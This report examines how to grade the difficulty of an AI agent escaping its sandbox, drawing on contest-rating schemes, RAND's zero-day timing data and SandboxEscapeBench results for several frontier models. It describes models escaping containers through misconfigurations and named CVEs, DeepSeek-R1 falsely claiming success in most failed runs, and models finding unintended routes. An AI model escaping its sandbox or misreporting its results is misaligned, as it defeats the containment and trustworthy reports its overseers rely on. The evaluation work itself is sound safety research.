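Irregular calls SOLVE a framework for making a judgement, "not an objective score", and expects experts to disagree about the same task. To check the ratings, it scored 16 tasks from DownUnderCTF 2023 and compared the scores with the contest's results. The comparison used R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. SOLVE scores had an R² of 0.83 with the number of teams that solved a task and 0.72 with first solve time, both on a logarithmic scale. The two contest measures had an R² of 0.88 with each other, so SOLVE's agreement with them was fairly close to the best that could be expected.

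Sixteen tasks is a small sample, and Irregular chose them. A stricter test would have outside raters score tasks before a contest opens. Irregular also reports that the contest authors' own labels, from beginner to hard, did about as well as SOLVE. SOLVE mainly adds a breakdown of where the difficulty lies, which is useful for grading a breach in which the agent had help with one part.

### SOLVE+

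An attack on a real network takes more than finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular extended its system in SOLVE+ with four further areas:

- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance, which means finding and connecting information about the target
- operational security, mainly avoiding detection
- social engineering, or manipulating people
- planning and orchestration, which means holding a long operation together and using varied tools and skills

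Raters divide an operation into steps and score each step in every area except planning, which gets one score for the whole operation. The formula for a single step is

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

where c₁ to cₙ are the scores in the n areas and ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting n − 1 ensures that an area with a score of 0 adds nothing. In Irregular's example, a step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security comes out at 3.2. If both scores are 3.0, the step comes out at 3.7.

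The same formula then combines the step scores, and a fifth of the planning score is added to the result. This works oddly for long operations. Ten steps that each score 3.0 combine to about 5.3 before any points for planning, the same as a single step of 5.3, but an agent that can do ten easy things in a row might be unable to do one thing of medium difficulty.

Irregular's own worked example is a ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4, in the easy band, but the exercise as a whole scored 5.4, in the medium band, because of the number of steps and the planning score of 4.2.

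An earlier, shorter version of *Introducing SOLVE+* warned that the single score "may be misleading" and recommended looking at the separate areas. The later article calls the total "coarse by design" and publishes a profile of the steps beside it. For a breach, the profile would separate an agent's persistence from its skill at finding flaws, since a total of 5.4 could come from a lot of one and very little of the other.

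### Tasks and solvers on one scale

Contest results mix up the difficulty of the tasks with the strength of the players. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, separates them. Its simplest version gives each solver an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A solver whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The chance of success rises to 88% if ability is 2 higher than difficulty and falls to 12% if it is 2 lower. Because the chance depends only on the gap between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), the analyst has to choose a zero point for the scale, such as the solvers' average ability. More elaborate versions let some tasks separate strong solvers from weak ones more sharply than others do.

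The analyst starts with a table of who tried which task and what happened, then looks for the abilities and task difficulties that make those results most likely. Not every participant has to try every task. Two contests can be put on the same scale if they have some teams or tasks in common.

Reports of breaches don't form such a table. If one agent gets out of one sandbox and a different agent gets out of another, the two events have no agent or sandbox in common. Each event fits equally well with a strong agent in a tight sandbox or a weak agent in a loose one. Missing failures make this worse. If the data contain only successes, raising the abilities or lowering the difficulties always improves the model's fit, so there is no best estimate.

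To use the method, developers would have to record whether the agent tried to escape in each run where it didn't get out. They would also have to run several models in the same sandbox with the same tools and budget. Suppose they rebuild a breached sandbox and give four models 20 runs each, with instructions to escape. Other tests have put the models' abilities at −1, 0, 1 and 2. If the models escape 2, 5, 10 and 15 times, the sandbox has a difficulty of about 1, because the model with an ability of 1 escapes half the time. Anyone could then compare the breach with every other task on that scale.

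The simple model also represents a solver's ability with one number, but an agent may be good at building exploits and poor at finding flaws. Its place on the scale would then depend on which tasks the testers picked. Irregular also questions whether the same tasks are hard for people and for AI models. If they aren't, testers can't use human results to grade a task's difficulty for an agent.

Difficulty can also change over time. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes a test on real phones, databases and other current systems, notes that a task becomes easier once somebody publishes the flaw it depends on. Irregular therefore considers one model's June run not comparable with another model's September run, even on the same version of the test.

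### Volunteers and solvable tasks

Contest players choose whether to enter and which tasks to attempt. First solve times come from the quickest of them, who may have specialised in that type of puzzle. A typical security professional could take much longer, but many excellent professionals never enter contests, so the winning time doesn't show the fastest a person could be. Readers can't learn much from a claim that an agent "beat the fastest team" unless they know which contest it was and how many teams entered.

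Players also know that every task has a solution. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution program for each Cybench task and ran it automatically to check that the task worked. Testers need this check to interpret failures, but a guaranteed solution removes a large part of the work of a real attacker, who doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

Searching programs that turn out to have no findable flaw can take most of the effort. Suppose a researcher needs 20 hours to search a program thoroughly, and one program in ten contains a flaw the researcher can find. In a contest, the organisers have already picked that program, so success takes up to 20 hours. Outside a contest, the researcher has to search ten programs on average for each success, which takes about 200 hours. Grading the flaw as a contest task would leave out nine tenths of that effort. An agent that finds a new way out of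 a sandbox without any hint that one exists has therefore done more than the same agent solving an equivalent contest task, unless it could make so many attempts that the failed ones didn't matter.

Testers have begun to remove the guarantee that a solution exists. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that testers were measuring "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". One response is Zero Energy, which has no planted route. *FrontierCyber* goes further. Irregular sets a goal on a real system without knowing in advance whether a model can reach it, or how.

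The drawback is that Irregular has to predict each task's difficulty from factors such as how readable and exposed the code is, how closely others have examined it, and how strong its defences are. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests the company ran with OpenAI, gives success rates for each band of predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
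| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly the stronger model, solving 86 of 226 tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol's 34. Astra solved more of the hard tasks than of the medium ones, and Sol did about equally well at every difficulty level below elite. The difficulty predictions therefore separated the elite tasks from the rest but ordered the others poorly. Irregular advises judging a model's ability by its results across the whole set, not by any one success, because a single prediction can be wrong.

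The zeros in the bottom row are hard to interpret. The elite tasks may need more skill than either model has. Some may also have no solution anyone could find, in which case even a much better model would score zero on them.

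## How long people take to find and exploit a flaw

Another way to grade a breach is to estimate how long the same work would take a skilled person. Contests provide times for puzzles designed to be solved. Times for real software are scarcer because people who look for new flaws professionally rarely publish records of their work. The best records are in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND.

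### Building the exploit

A group of exploit developers, which RAND calls BUSBY, gave Ablon and Bogart data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. RAND counts a flaw as a zero-day until a fix is public, a slightly broader definition than the one used so far. Ablon and Bogart think the collection resembles what a technically advanced government might hold.

For the 159 exploits with known start and finish dates, the median time from someone at BUSBY finding the flaw to having a fully working exploit was 22 days. Most took between 6 and 37 days. The shortest took 1 day and the longest 955.

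| Time from finding the flaw to a working exploit | Exploits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 days | 55 | 35% |
| 10 to 30 days | 52 | 33% |
| 30 to 90 days | 36 | 23% |
| More than 90 days | 16 | 10% |

A few very slow projects pull the mean well above the median. RAND's counts imply that it was at least about 40 days.

These are calendar days, and nobody recorded the hours worked. If a researcher put a flaw aside for three months and then finished the exploit in a week, the recorded time is more than three months. The two slowest projects each took two years or more because the developers had trouble making the exploits reliable. Other delays arose when an exploit had to combine several flaws or when a customer wanted it to work on several versions of a product.

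For grading a breach, 22 days is probably too high because BUSBY's customers needed exploits that worked dependably on other people's machines. An agent leaving a sandbox needs its attack to work only once, on the machine it is already running on. But the figure is also too low in some ways. BUSBY's developers were specialists who could reuse parts of earlier exploits, so a good programmer from another field would have been much slower. The data also leave out flaws that BUSBY found but never managed to exploit.

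### Finding the flaw

BUSBY kept no record of how long its researchers searched before finding each flaw, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams, companies and individuals involved in exploit development. One company said its searches took about a month on average and very rarely more than two. Another estimated two to three weeks. From all the answers, Ablon and Bogart put the usual range at two weeks to three months and the average at a month. People in the trade told them that finding a flaw generally takes longer than building the exploit.

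The time it takes to find a flaw depends heavily on the method. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Setting one up for a particular program can be slow, but one interviewee said the fuzzer might then find a flaw within seconds. Flaws found this quickly are mostly shallow. Reading code by hand takes days, weeks or sometimes months, and can find flaws that fuzzers miss.

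By one estimate, finding a usable flaw in an operating system kernel, the part of the host that containers share, often takes at least three to four weeks of reading code. For virtual machines, another estimate is that a customer may hire a team to search one product for six months. The team may find many flaws in that time, so the time per flaw could be much shorter.

The three-month upper end partly reflects when teams give up. A researcher typically searches a product for a week to a month and, if nothing turns up, may pass it to a colleague. After two or three rounds, the team usually moves on. Flaws that would take a year to find are therefore mostly absent from these estimates. RAND cites one group that had been examining the same product for 18 months as an example of a company searching a product critical to its own business.

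### How long flaws stay unknown

A flaw that other researchers miss for years might seem hard to find. Ablon and Bogart estimated that BUSBY's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before someone made the underlying flaw public. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended in March 2016, so Ablon and Bogart had to assume a constant rate of disclosure to calculate the average. Under that assumption, an average of 6.9 years means that about 13% of the remaining flaws become public each year.

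RAND's other estimate is lower. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.7% of the stock. The yearly results varied widely, and a median gives little weight to years when outsiders found many flaws at once.

A flaw may last a long time because it is well hidden, because few people have looked at that part of the program, or because the program contains so many flaws that two researchers seldom find the same one. RAND found no property of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last, and the time needed to build an exploit made no difference either. Of BUSBY's five exploits for hypervisors or virtual machines, only two had become public, one because BUSBY disclosed it deliberately. Five cases are too few to show that such flaws are unusually hard to find.

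### From publication to the first attack

Anyone can start building an exploit once a flaw is public, but the delay before the first attack may not show how long that takes. Published figures for this delay vary widely. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses records from the security company VulnCheck to measure the time from a CVE's publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's full version, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives the spread.

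| Time from publication to first known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10% | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 13% | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 13% | 11% |

The median may have fallen because the list contained newer flaws, even if attackers took just as long to build exploits. Flaws more than two years old made up 26% of the 2025 list but 19% of the 2026 list. The number of new CVEs also rose by 45% in six months, which gave attackers many more recent flaws to choose from.

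Rapid7, another security company, reports much shorter delays. In its data for the third quarter of 2026, 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked.

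Mandiant, Google's security company, reports the mean time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation, which is negative when exploitation comes first. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025.

The mean can be negative because attackers exploit zero-days before a patch exists. If they exploited seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three flaws 30 days after it, the mean would be −5 days. Mandiant's sample for 2023 had a mean of 5 days, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 flaws in that sample were zero-days. Google's count of exploited zero-days rose from 78 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, according to Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026). The mean therefore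 depends heavily on the share of zero-days in the sample and on how long before the patch attackers began exploiting them, and it is very weak evidence of how long anyone spent building an exploit.

### Difficulty and attackers' interest

Even for flaws that attackers exploit only after publication, the delay between publication and detection includes the time until someone decides to attack the product, the time they take to get an exploit working, and the time until a defender notices. Like the first solve time in a contest, this delay also reflects only the fastest of an unknown number of competitors.

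Two flaws from 2023 show how difficulty affects the time attackers take to exploit a flaw. A payments plugin for WordPress failed to check users' identity properly, and attackers used this flaw soon after an exploit became available. A memory flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software got immediate publicity and public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant's analysts explained the difference: the plugin flaw was far simpler and suited automated attacks, while the Fortinet flaw required getting past several protections.

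Most flaws attract too little interest for the delay to be measured. Of the 2023 flaws with at least one public exploit or demonstration, 72% had no known attacks.

Easier discovery has not yet led to much more exploitation. Garrity found that new CVEs rose by 45% over six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the overall rate. Some of those flaws were only weeks or months old, so the share will probably rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), however, concludes that AI is already measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

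### Which flaws get public exploit code

An investigator needs to know whether an agent could have copied an exploit. *SECSCORE* (Santana, Cogo and Oliveira de Sá, 2024) cites an earlier finding that only about 4% of CVEs get public exploit code within a year of publication, so for most published flaws there has been nothing to copy. When code does appear, it typically appears within two days. Much of that code probably existed before the CVE did, so the two days don't measure the work involved.

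More recent counts are higher. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found public or functional exploit code for 19% of the 21,667 flaws it collected in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 CVEs from 2025. It linked much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated demonstration code, some of which doesn't work or is misleading. Someone therefore has to run a file labelled as an exploit to find out whether it saved an agent weeks or wasted its time.

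Vulnerability databases are an unreliable way to check whether exploit code exists for a flaw. The exploit maturity field in CVSS is meant to record this, but experts have to update it by hand. In the database that Santana and colleagues examined, the field was still undefined for about 90% of flaws published seven years earlier.

### Prices as a measure of effort

One might expect buyers to pay more for more difficult exploits. To compare prices with effort, Ablon and Bogart first estimated the cost of labour. They assumed a salary of $150,000, overheads of 40% and 261 working days a year, which comes to about $805 a day. A month of searching and 22 days of building take about 37 working days, so the labour for one exploit costs roughly $30,000. Failed searches, equipment and testing would add to that.

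The table shows how many days of work some payments from 2015 and 2016 would have bought at that rate.

| Payment | Amount | Working days at $805 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per flaw on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, 2015 | $650 | less than 1 |
| Typical exploit sold to governments, around 2016 | $50,000 to $100,000 | 62 to 124 |
| Highest reward in Apple's bounty programme, 2016 | $200,000 | about 250 |
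| FBI's reported payment for a way to unlock an iPhone, 2016 | about $1 million | about 1,240 |

The FBI's supplier is very unlikely to have needed nearly five years of labour. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the price was higher because the FBI urgently wanted to get into one phone. Apple's maximum reward for a flaw in its own products was a fifth of that price, though the two payments may not have bought the same thing. A company running a bounty programme often needs only enough information to fix the flaw, while a government usually wants a finished exploit and continued secrecy.

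Prices for browser exploits show the same problem. One person familiar with the trade told RAND that exploits for the Tor Browser sold for about a hundred times what bounty programmes paid for flaws in Firefox. Tor Browser is a modified version of Firefox, so the work is unlikely to have differed by nearly that much. People use Tor to hide their identity, which makes exploits for it valuable to police and intelligence agencies.

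Bounty programmes also tend to pay more for an exploit that escapes a sandbox. Part of the premium may be for the extra work of defeating another layer of protection, but part is for the greater access the buyer gets. Buyers also pay more for a flaw in a product with few other known flaws. Quoted prices may be unreliable, since several people told RAND that sellers commonly exaggerate what they charge to push up the market.

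A high price for an exploit is weak evidence that the breach was hard. A large bounty that stays unclaimed for years is stronger evidence, since it suggests many capable people tried and failed, or had better offers elsewhere.

### How far to trust experts' estimates

RAND had no measured search times, so it couldn't check its interviewees' estimates directly, but another research team's output allows a rough check. That team told Ablon and Bogart that each of its researchers delivered about four working exploits a year, or one every 65 working days. RAND's estimate of a month to find a flaw, plus its median time to build an exploit, comes to only 37 working days. Both numbers may be right, since the difference could come from failed searches, flaws that proved useless, or maintenance of older exploits. But someone who used the 37-day figure to predict the team's output would expect nearly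 twice as many exploits as it delivered.

Experts disagree far more about some other quantities, such as the share of crashes or bugs that turn into usable exploits. One expert said 0.5% to 1%, others gave figures between 15% and 30%, and one said as much as 50% with a method designed to avoid useless bugs. Some of this spread reflects real differences between products and methods, but it also means that a single expert's estimate could be badly wrong.

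Experts seem better at judging which of two tasks is harder than at estimating how many hours either will take. In Irregular's ratings, for example, raters ordered tasks fairly well when they knew the solutions, but less well when they had to predict the difficulty of real targets. Experts making an estimate after a breach have the advantage of knowing the route. Investigators can check the experts' accuracy by asking them to estimate times for other tasks that have already been timed.

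### Human times for grading a breach

The table gives calendar time for a specialist or small team, using RAND's figures where they apply.

| What the agent did | Usual range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Used an open setting | no data | no data |
| Used a known flaw with working public code | no data, but normally less than building the exploit | no data |
| Built an exploit for a known flaw | 6 to 37 days | 1 to 955 days |
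| Found a new flaw | 2 weeks to 3 months | seconds, with a fuzzer already set up, to 18 months or more |
| Found a new flaw and built the exploit | about 3 weeks to 4 months | a day or so to several years |

The third row applies if the agent knew about as much as a BUSBY researcher who had just found the flaw. A brief CVE entry may contain much less information, in which case the agent also had to work out where the flaw was. The last row is the sum of the previous two rows, which is crude because a flaw that is quick to find may be slow to exploit.

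These ranges are too wide to rank two breaches of the same kind. Even within the usual range for building an exploit, the longest time is six times the shortest. The ranges also can't be compared directly with AI time horizons, which are measured in hours of human work. At eight hours a day, RAND's 37 working days come to about 300 hours, and the team that delivered four exploits a year spent about 520 hours on each.

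All of RAND's times also predate 2017. Software makers have since added protections that make many exploits harder to build, and researchers now have better tools, including AI. For a particular breach, an investigator could get a more useful figure by rebuilding the sandbox and timing several specialists as they try to break out. The specialists would need the same starting information as the agent, and the results should include anyone who gave up.

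## SandboxEscapeBench and its five levels of difficulty

RAND did not collect times for escaping a sandbox through an open setting or through a known flaw with public attack code. Researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI have since published expert estimates for both as part of SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced it in March 2026 as the first systematic test of this ability, and Marchand and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

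### How the test works

Each of the 18 tasks puts a model in a container with a deliberately planted weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine, and the flag is a line of text in a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. A model succeeds if it submits the exact text, which shows that it read one file it shouldn't have been able to reach. After a success, the virtual machine still separates the model from the computer running the test.

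The model can run commands and, in most tasks, has administrator rights inside the container. It has internet access but no search tool. Its instructions say that it is in a container, should get out, and is working for a security company with permission to do so. They don't name the weakness. Nobody monitors the model or tries to stop it, so it doesn't need stealth. The test therefore measures ability under favourable conditions, whereas O’Rahilly and Kaviani measured propensity.

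Eight of the tasks use misconfigurations and ten use public CVEs dating from 2016 to 2024, and none requires a new vulnerability. The weaknesses are in the operating system's kernel, the software that runs containers, and orchestration software, which manages containers across several machines. Marchand and colleagues chose weaknesses that occur in real systems and had reproducible attack code available, and they wrote a working solution for every task.

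### The five levels

| Level | What the task requires | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using an obvious misconfiguration directly | 3 misconfigurations | under 10 minutes |
| 2 | A well-known technique and a little exploration | 3 misconfigurations | 10 to 30 minutes |
| 3 | Specific knowledge or several steps, perhaps adapting existing attack code | 2 misconfigurations, 5 CVEs | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
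| 4 | Research, or an attack in several phases, on a complex CVE | 2 CVEs | 30 minutes to about an hour |
| 5 | Deep understanding of the kernel or the container software | 3 CVEs | 1 to 2 hours |

The estimates assume a security professional who is familiar with container escapes and CTF tasks, knows that the goal is to escape, and can look things up online. They also assume a fairly direct route, so they leave out most of the time a person would lose on wrong guesses. Nobody timed people doing the tasks.

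Even the longest estimate, two hours, is much shorter than the median of 22 days that BUSBY's developers took to build an exploit. Most of the difference probably comes from the public attack code, which a professional can adapt instead of writing an exploit from scratch.

Marchand and colleagues write that they based the levels on estimated time, but the times alone don't produce this order. Three of the seven level-3 tasks are estimated at one to two hours, the same as every level-5 task and longer than either level-4 task. The descriptions of the upper levels are mostly about knowledge. A level-5 breach may therefore have replaced no more human labour than a level-3 one, although fewer people could have done it.

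### How far the raters agree

One expert supplied the ratings used in the results. Two others then rated all 18 tasks independently from the same descriptions of the levels. Marchand and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (disagreement observed ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The version for ordered ratings gives larger gaps more weight, so ratings of 3 and 5 count as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 3 and 4. The three experts' alpha was 0.816, so they disagreed about 18% as much as they would have by chance. No two of them differed by more than two levels on any task, though each pair gave identical ratings to only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks.

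Most of this agreement comes from separating misconfigurations from software flaws (CVEs). All three experts put every misconfiguration at level 3 or below and every CVE at level 3 or above. If we apply the same formula to the ten CVE tasks alone, alpha falls to about 0.27. On two of those tasks, one expert chose level 3, another level 4 and the third level 5. Ten tasks spread over three levels are too few for a stable coefficient, and alpha tends to be low when all the items are similar. Still, the ratings are better evidence that CVE tasks are harder than misconfiguration tasks than that one CVE task is harder than another.

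### The first results

In the first round, Marchand and colleagues tested nine models, giving each five runs per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per run. Of the 810 planned runs, 760 finished. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2 and in 40% of runs at level 3. In the March 2026 version of the paper, no model escaped at level 4 or 5.

Smaller models escaped much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of all runs, compared with 49% for Opus 4.5, and never succeeded above level 2. GPT-5-nano failed most of its runs even at level 1.

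At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both succeeded on the same three of the seven tasks in at least four runs out of five, and never on the other four. The 40% at this level therefore doesn't mean that they had a moderate chance on each task. Two of the three tasks were misconfigurations, so at that point both models could use all eight misconfigurations in the benchmark but only one of its ten CVEs.

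The success rates are also rough, because each model had only five runs per task. If a model fails all five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends to 43%. Pooling the runs at level 3 gives a narrower interval of 26% to 56%, but this treats the runs as independent. A model usually solved a task either nearly every time or never, so the pooled result is better evidence about these seven tasks than about level-3 tasks in general.

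The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. This held only on average over many tasks. On some tasks, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, as if the model had to do a minimum amount of work before it could succeed. For those tasks, one long run is a better use of tokens than many short ones.

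### Finding the weakness and exploiting it

To separate the two skills, Marchand and colleagues repeated the tasks with a hint that named the type of weakness or the CVE. They report the results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which had scored almost the same without hints. The hint doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks and let it succeed with far fewer tokens. It made little difference to GPT-5, except at budgets below about 100,000 tokens, where both models improved a lot.

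Suppose a model identifies the weakness with probability f and, once it knows the weakness, exploits it with probability e. It then succeeds with probability f × e without a hint and e with one, so dividing the first rate by the second gives f. If the hint doubled Opus 4.5's success rate, f was about one half on those tasks, so the model failed to identify about half of the weaknesses it could have exploited. For GPT-5 the ratio was close to 1, so it seems to have identified nearly every weakness it could exploit, with its remaining failures coming at the exploitation stage.

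The calculation assumes that a hint doesn't affect exploitation, which may be wrong. Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learned useful things about its environment while exploring without a hint, and that the hint may have narrowed its search too early. If so, f for GPT-5 was lower than the ratio implies.

"Finding" a weakness here means that the model had to identify which publicly documented weakness was present, for instance by matching a software version to a CVE from its training data. This is much easier than discovering an unreported flaw.

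### Why GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but escaped in only 27% of runs, compared with 50% for GPT-5 in the March version. Marchand and colleagues hypothesize that recent training weakened the model's skills as an agent, but say they can't test this without knowing how OpenAI trained it.

The run records suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap, which is that GPT-5.2 sometimes refused tasks and tended to give up early. In a check of one run per task, it refused 3 of the 18 tasks within its first five messages. In 92% of its failed runs in that check, it stopped issuing commands before using up its token budget, which the Claude models never did. A later search of all the runs found refusal-like language in about 46% of GPT-5.2's runs.

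The early refusals can't fully explain GPT-5.2's lower score, because it did worse than GPT-5 on five tasks. Giving up early could explain the rest, but a model may also give up because it can't find another approach. The 27% is therefore a lower bound on GPT-5.2's ability, and possibly well below it. These scores show that OpenAI's newer model escaped containers less often when given these instructions, but not that it was less able to escape them.

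The records also show why investigators shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of a breach. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 70% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 12 wrong flags per run.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the question of saturation

The ICML version of the paper adds newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once. Marchand and colleagues conclude that the benchmark became saturated within months, leaving little room to measure further improvement. They compare Mythos Preview's result with that of Opus 4.5, which succeeded in 56% of runs.

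As labelled, the two figures can't be compared, because one is a share of runs and the other is a share of tasks solved at least once. The detailed results suggest that the label is wrong. Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 tasks (56%) at least once and escaped in 52% of its runs. The like-for-like comparisons are therefore 56% against 100% for tasks solved at least once, and 52% against 84% for runs. The table gives the share of successful runs from the ICML version. In that version, Opus 4.5 succeeded twice on a level-5 task that the March version recorded as unsolved.

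| Model | Token limit | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 93% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
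| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

The newer models also had 40 times as many tokens as Opus 4.5. Since success tended to rise with the budget, some of their improvement may come from the longer runs. On the tasks it failed, Opus 4.5 was still working when it reached its token limit, so it might have solved more of them with 100 million tokens. A fair test of progress would count only what the newer models achieved within their first 2.5 million tokens.

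Mythos Preview was clearly the strongest model at these tasks. The larger budget may have contributed to the general rise, but it can't explain Mythos Preview's lead over the other three newer models, which had the same limit. Those three escaped in 64% to 68% of runs, and none of them solved a level-4 task.

Counting a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five runs is a lenient standard. Mythos Preview solved one level-4 task in one of five runs and the other in two of five. If its observed success rates were its true ones, it would solve all 18 tasks in only about 60% of repeats of the whole experiment.

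On the other hand, 84% may understate what Mythos Preview could do. In all 14 of its failed runs, the sandbox stopped working, usually because of something the model had done. In half of these runs, the trouble began within the first 16% of the model's turns, and the model could do nothing useful afterwards. Counting these runs as failures is reasonable, because an intruder who crashes the target has failed and may have alerted its owner. But operators often restart crashed sandboxes automatically, which would let an agent try again.

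The benchmark is close to saturated for most purposes, since a much better model than Mythos Preview could improve noticeably only at level 4 and on a few tasks elsewhere. The phrase "within months" is harder to accept as a measure of how fast ability rose, because the testers changed the budget as well as the models.

Sorting the same results by the kind of weakness gives a clearer picture of what improved.

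| Model | Successful runs on the 8 misconfigurations | Successful runs on the 10 CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 98% | 74% |

Almost all the progress was in exploiting published flaws. The best models of the first round could already exploit the misconfigurations nearly every time, so we learn very little about a later model's progress from its escape through a similar one. The benchmark can't show whether the newer models also became better at finding new flaws.

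The results also cast doubt on the order of the top two levels. All four newer models did better at level 5 than at level 4, although the level-5 tasks have longer time estimates. This may be because both level-4 tasks combine a published flaw with something else on the host, so knowing the CVE gives only part of the answer. It could also be a coincidence, since level 4 has only two tasks. Still, it illustrates Irregular's concern that people and AI models may find different tasks hard.

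A task's level may also overstate what a particular success required, because models sometimes found routes the designers hadn't intended. The designers then closed the ones they discovered.

### CVSS scores beside the expert ratings

SandboxEscapeBench offers a small test of whether CVSS scores track difficulty, because experts rated each task without using the scores. The eight misconfigurations range from level 1 to level 3, but they have no CVE and so can't be included. Marchand and colleagues give CVSS scores for three of the ten CVE tasks.

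| CVE | Kind of weakness | CVSS score | Levels given by the three experts | Mythos Preview's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-0811 | Unchecked setting in container software | 8.8 | 5, 4, 3 | 5 of 5 |
| CVE-2022-0492 | Missing permission check in the kernel | 7.8 | 3, 3, 3 | 5 of 5 |
| CVE-2019-1002101 | File-copying flaw in an orchestration tool | 5.5 | 4, 3, 4 | 1 of 5 |

The first expert rated the highest-scoring CVE as the hardest, but the lowest-scoring one as the second hardest. The third expert rated the lowest-scoring CVE as the hardest of the three. Mythos Preview also had more trouble with that CVE, which scores 5.5, than with either of the others, and no other model solved it.

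Three flaws are far too few to establish a correlation in either direction, but they show that a task most models can't do can involve a flaw with a middling CVSS score. We'd expect this, because the score adds points for damage and for ease of access. The 5.5 also rates only the flaw itself, which is one part of a longer route out of the container, so an investigator who graded a breach by that number would miss most of the work.

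Even these scores aren't fixed. The March version of the paper gave CVE-2022-0492 a 7.0, not a 7.8. The change doesn't affect the order here, but it would among flaws with closer scores.

Even with all ten scores, CVSS would be a poor scale of difficulty because it leaves out most of the skill an exploit takes. The experts' ratings are uncertain within the CVE tasks, but they are at least estimates of difficulty.

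### What the benchmark leaves out

Every container in the benchmark has a planted weakness, so the results can't directly show how well an up-to-date, carefully configured container would hold. In the first round, Marchand and colleagues saw no model discover a new vulnerability, and concluded that such containers were still adequate for the models of the time. The solved tasks are weak evidence for this, because a model that could use the planted weakness didn't need to find a new one. The unsolved tasks are somewhat better evidence, because there the models needed another way out, but only the Claude models consistently kept trying until their tokens ran out. Marchand and colleagues advise developers not to treat a plain Docker container, the most common kind, as sufficient by default.

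The agents were also fairly simple, with no web search, no memory between runs and no separate planning tools, any of which might have raised their scores. The benchmark did not test escapes from the virtual machine, so even a perfect score would not show whether an agent could break out of the stronger form of isolation that large cloud providers use.

The public tasks rely on weaknesses that people have written about for years, so memorisation may raise the scores, as it may have on Cybench. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, partly for this reason. Publishing the benchmark's code could make memorisation a bigger problem for models trained later.

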